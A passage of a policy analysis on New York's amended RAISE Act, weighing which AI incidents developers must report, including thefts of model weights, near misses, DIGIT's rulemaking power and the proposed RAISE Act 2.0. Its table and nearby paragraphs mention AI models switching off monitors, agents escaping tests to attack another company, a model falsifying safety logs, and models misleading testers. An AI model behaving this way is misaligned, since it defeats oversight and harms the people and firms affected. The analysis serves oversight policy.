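The amended Act reduces the danger of disclosure by exempting reports from the freedom of information law, and a report can leave out the technical details of an attack. A wider definition of a safety incident would therefore be safer under the amended Act than under the original, which apparently had no such exemption.

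These protections are still incomplete. The New York State Senate's amending bill requires DIGIT to take "all reasonable precautions" to restrict access to reports about internal use of models, but not to other incident reports, such as one about customers misusing a public model. The bill also allows, but does not require, DIGIT to consider the risk to trade secrets and security before passing a report to another agency. Lawmakers who wanted more reports could require both protections for every incident report.

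DIGIT will in any case hold the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use. A summary of what a company's unreleased models can do may well be more sensitive than a notice that someone stole a file. If the state can keep the summaries safe, it can presumably protect the notices too.

### Warnings before anyone is hurt

If a developer reports a theft of model weights within three days, the state can tell the police and federal agencies, which can look for the thieves. Officials can warn likely targets, such as hospitals or water utilities. If the model can help with biological weapons, they can ask companies that sell custom DNA to watch for suspicious customers. Once the thieves have carried out an attack, most of these measures come too late to help its victims.

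DIGIT has no power to take most of these measures itself, so an early report is useful only if the office passes it on quickly, which the amended Act permits. Without a state law, each company would decide for itself whether to call the federal authorities. Many responsible companies probably would, and Anthropic told the government about its models' unintended actions on official websites.

Ben Snyder, director of state policy at Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, objects to this dependence on companies' goodwill. In StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), he said that much of what regulators know about AI risks comes from voluntary disclosures or from employees who sometimes damage their careers by speaking out. GovAI similarly found that, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, the public had learned of recent incidents only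 from independent research and from disclosures by AI firms, government evaluators, and the companies that the firms' agents had broken into.

Many safety systems collect reports of near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes them in its working definition of an incident, though it acknowledges that there was no agreed definition for AI. Near misses are useful partly because they are more common than harmful events. Suppose that one loss of control in a hundred injures somebody. After 50 losses of control, there would be a 60% chance that nobody had been hurt and that the state had received no report under the clause on loss of control. If all 50 were reported, officials could look for common causes.

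Evidence from incidents can also help lawmakers decide when to regulate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes their dilemma: if they act too early, they may entrench bad rules, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious risks. California's SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about AI risks, but the report says the state still needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Requiring an injury before an incident is reportable works against that aim, because it keeps evidence about most failures from the government until one of them causes serious harm.

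GovAI recommends mandatory reports of near misses, including those during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends trying out "safe harbor" arrangements, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. This responds to a problem identified by Matias and Zhang of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, who say the Act gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. A company that reports an embarrassing event invites an investigation that a rival may escape by staying silent. Widening the definition without such protection could lead companies to investigate possible incidents less closely, so the two reforms should be adopted together.

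### The Act's own findings

One of the amending bill's findings is that incident reporting lets the government "monitor effectively in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Such a capability can emerge long before anyone uses it to cause harm. But three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm, so reports of them would reveal a new capability only after it had hurt someone.

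The finding is a strong argument for changing the definition but a weak one for reading the current definition more broadly. Lawmakers adopted the finding and the injury condition in the same bill, and a court would not use a general statement of purpose to ignore the words "results in death or bodily injury". A defender of the amended text could also argue that lawmakers expected the deception clause and the quarterly summaries to reveal new capabilities.

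### What the other duties would catch

The table tests that defence on events that have injured nobody.

| Event | Would a quarterly summary reveal it? | Would the deception clause cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders steal a model's weights | Probably not | No |
| A model openly switches off its monitor during in-house work | Probably, within about three months | No |
| A broken filter lets customers obtain instructions for a nerve agent | No, because customers' use is not internal use | No |
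| Agents escape from a test and attack another company | Probably, if testing counts as internal use | Probably not, unless they also deceive the developer |
| A startup with little revenue finds that its model has falsified safety logs | No, because only large developers send summaries | Yes, if the event demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk |

How much the summaries reveal depends on the quality of the developer's own assessments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 does not require a company's safety commitments to be adequate, so a company could in effect promise to do almost nothing. New York's summaries have the same weakness, because the Act requires a summary of "any assessment" but sets no standard for how thorough the assessment must be.

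A more basic limitation of the deception clause is that a developer can report only the deception it discovers. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimize this. Developers are therefore likely to report only clumsy deception to DIGIT.

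Neither duty gives the state prompt notice of a theft or a broken filter. A wider definition is easiest to justify for thefts of model weights, because they are easy to identify, should be rare and often can't be reversed. Lawmakers could require a report whenever someone steals a model that the developer's own tests show could pose a catastrophic risk. This rule would be much less vague than the evidence condition and would produce few trivial reports. A wider definition is harder to justify for failed filters and other misuse, where any rule would need a minimum level of seriousness that companies could apply consistently.

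Neither New York definition would do much to address the risks of smaller models. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads by itself) that adapts to each new device. Matias and Zhang would rather judge a system's risk by its autonomy, its tools and where people deploy it than by the computing power used to train it.

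### Whether DIGIT could widen the definition by rule

DIGIT could make rules clarifying undefined terms in the four kinds of incident, but it very probably could not add a fifth kind or remove the injury condition. Under the Act, a critical safety incident "means any of the following", which makes the list complete. A rule could not count a theft without an injury under a definition that requires an injury.

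DIGIT's better option would be to create a separate duty, under another name, to report such thefts. Section 1429 authorizes DIGIT to adopt rules to implement the Act and to "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would promote safety and transparency. The latter clause would be almost pointless if it let DIGIT consider requirements but not impose them, as a developer could argue, because any office can consider an idea without permission.

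The more serious objection is that DIGIT would be bringing back part of a definition that covered dangerous thefts and that lawmakers repealed. New York's courts do not let agencies settle major policy questions that belong to the legislature. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a public health council had adopted after lawmakers repeatedly failed to agree on their own. DIGIT could reply that its statute expressly mentions additional reporting. A rule requiring large developers to list thefts alongside their quarterly summaries would be easier to defend than a new 72-hour duty, because it would look less like the repealed definition.

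Even a valid rule would fit awkwardly with the rest of the Act. The freedom of information exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents and assessments of risk from internal use, so a theft report might have to rely on general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets. The penalty would also be open to dispute. The penalty for failing to report an incident applies only to incidents in section 1422, so the attorney general would have to argue that the theft report was a document "required to be published or transmitted under this article".

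DIGIT can avoid these difficulties by asking lawmakers to change the definition. Its annual reports must include any updates it recommends to the Act.

### RAISE Act 2.0

At the end of October 2026, Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced S10731, known as the RAISE Act 2.0. According to StateScoop, it would require companies to report significant increases in a model's risk, or in its ability to automate research, within 72 hours. StateScoop presents this as an additional duty, so the bill appears to add a second trigger for reports while leaving the definition of a critical safety incident, with its four kinds, unchanged.

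The new trigger would restore some of what the evidence condition covered. It would also cover increases in risk that don't come from a listed kind of event. If routine tests showed that a new model could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, the developer might have to report the result, which the original text did not require. The word "significant" would exclude the tiny increases that made the original condition broad, although companies and the state would still have to agree on a baseline.

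The trigger would less clearly cover stolen weights. A theft does not change what a model can do, so a developer could argue that the model itself had not become riskier. The state would answer that the same model is more dangerous when a criminal has it. Since the sponsors saw theft as a reason for the original definition, it would make sense for them to mention it explicitly.

The bill would apply to frontier developers that have spent more than $1 billion on development over three years. They would include well-funded companies that have not yet released a product and so may not have enough revenue to count as large developers under the current Act. A smaller developer would have only the existing duty to report critical safety incidents.

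The bill's other provisions are more ambitious. Covered companies would report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated, and independent examiners licensed by the state would check their safety practices. DIGIT could limit the computing power a company uses for training or automated research if necessary to reduce catastrophic risks, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop dangerous activities.

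Snyder supports the bill and considers the examiners one of its most important parts. Snyder told StateScoop that the outside researchers who studied the Hugging Face intrusion had only a few days and limited access to OpenAI's information. With a wider definition, the state would learn that something had happened, but it would still need experts to test the company's explanation.

The bill may take some time to become law. If it does not pass by the end of 2026, when New York's two-year legislative term ends, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027. The amended definition will take effect that month whether or not they reintroduce the bill.
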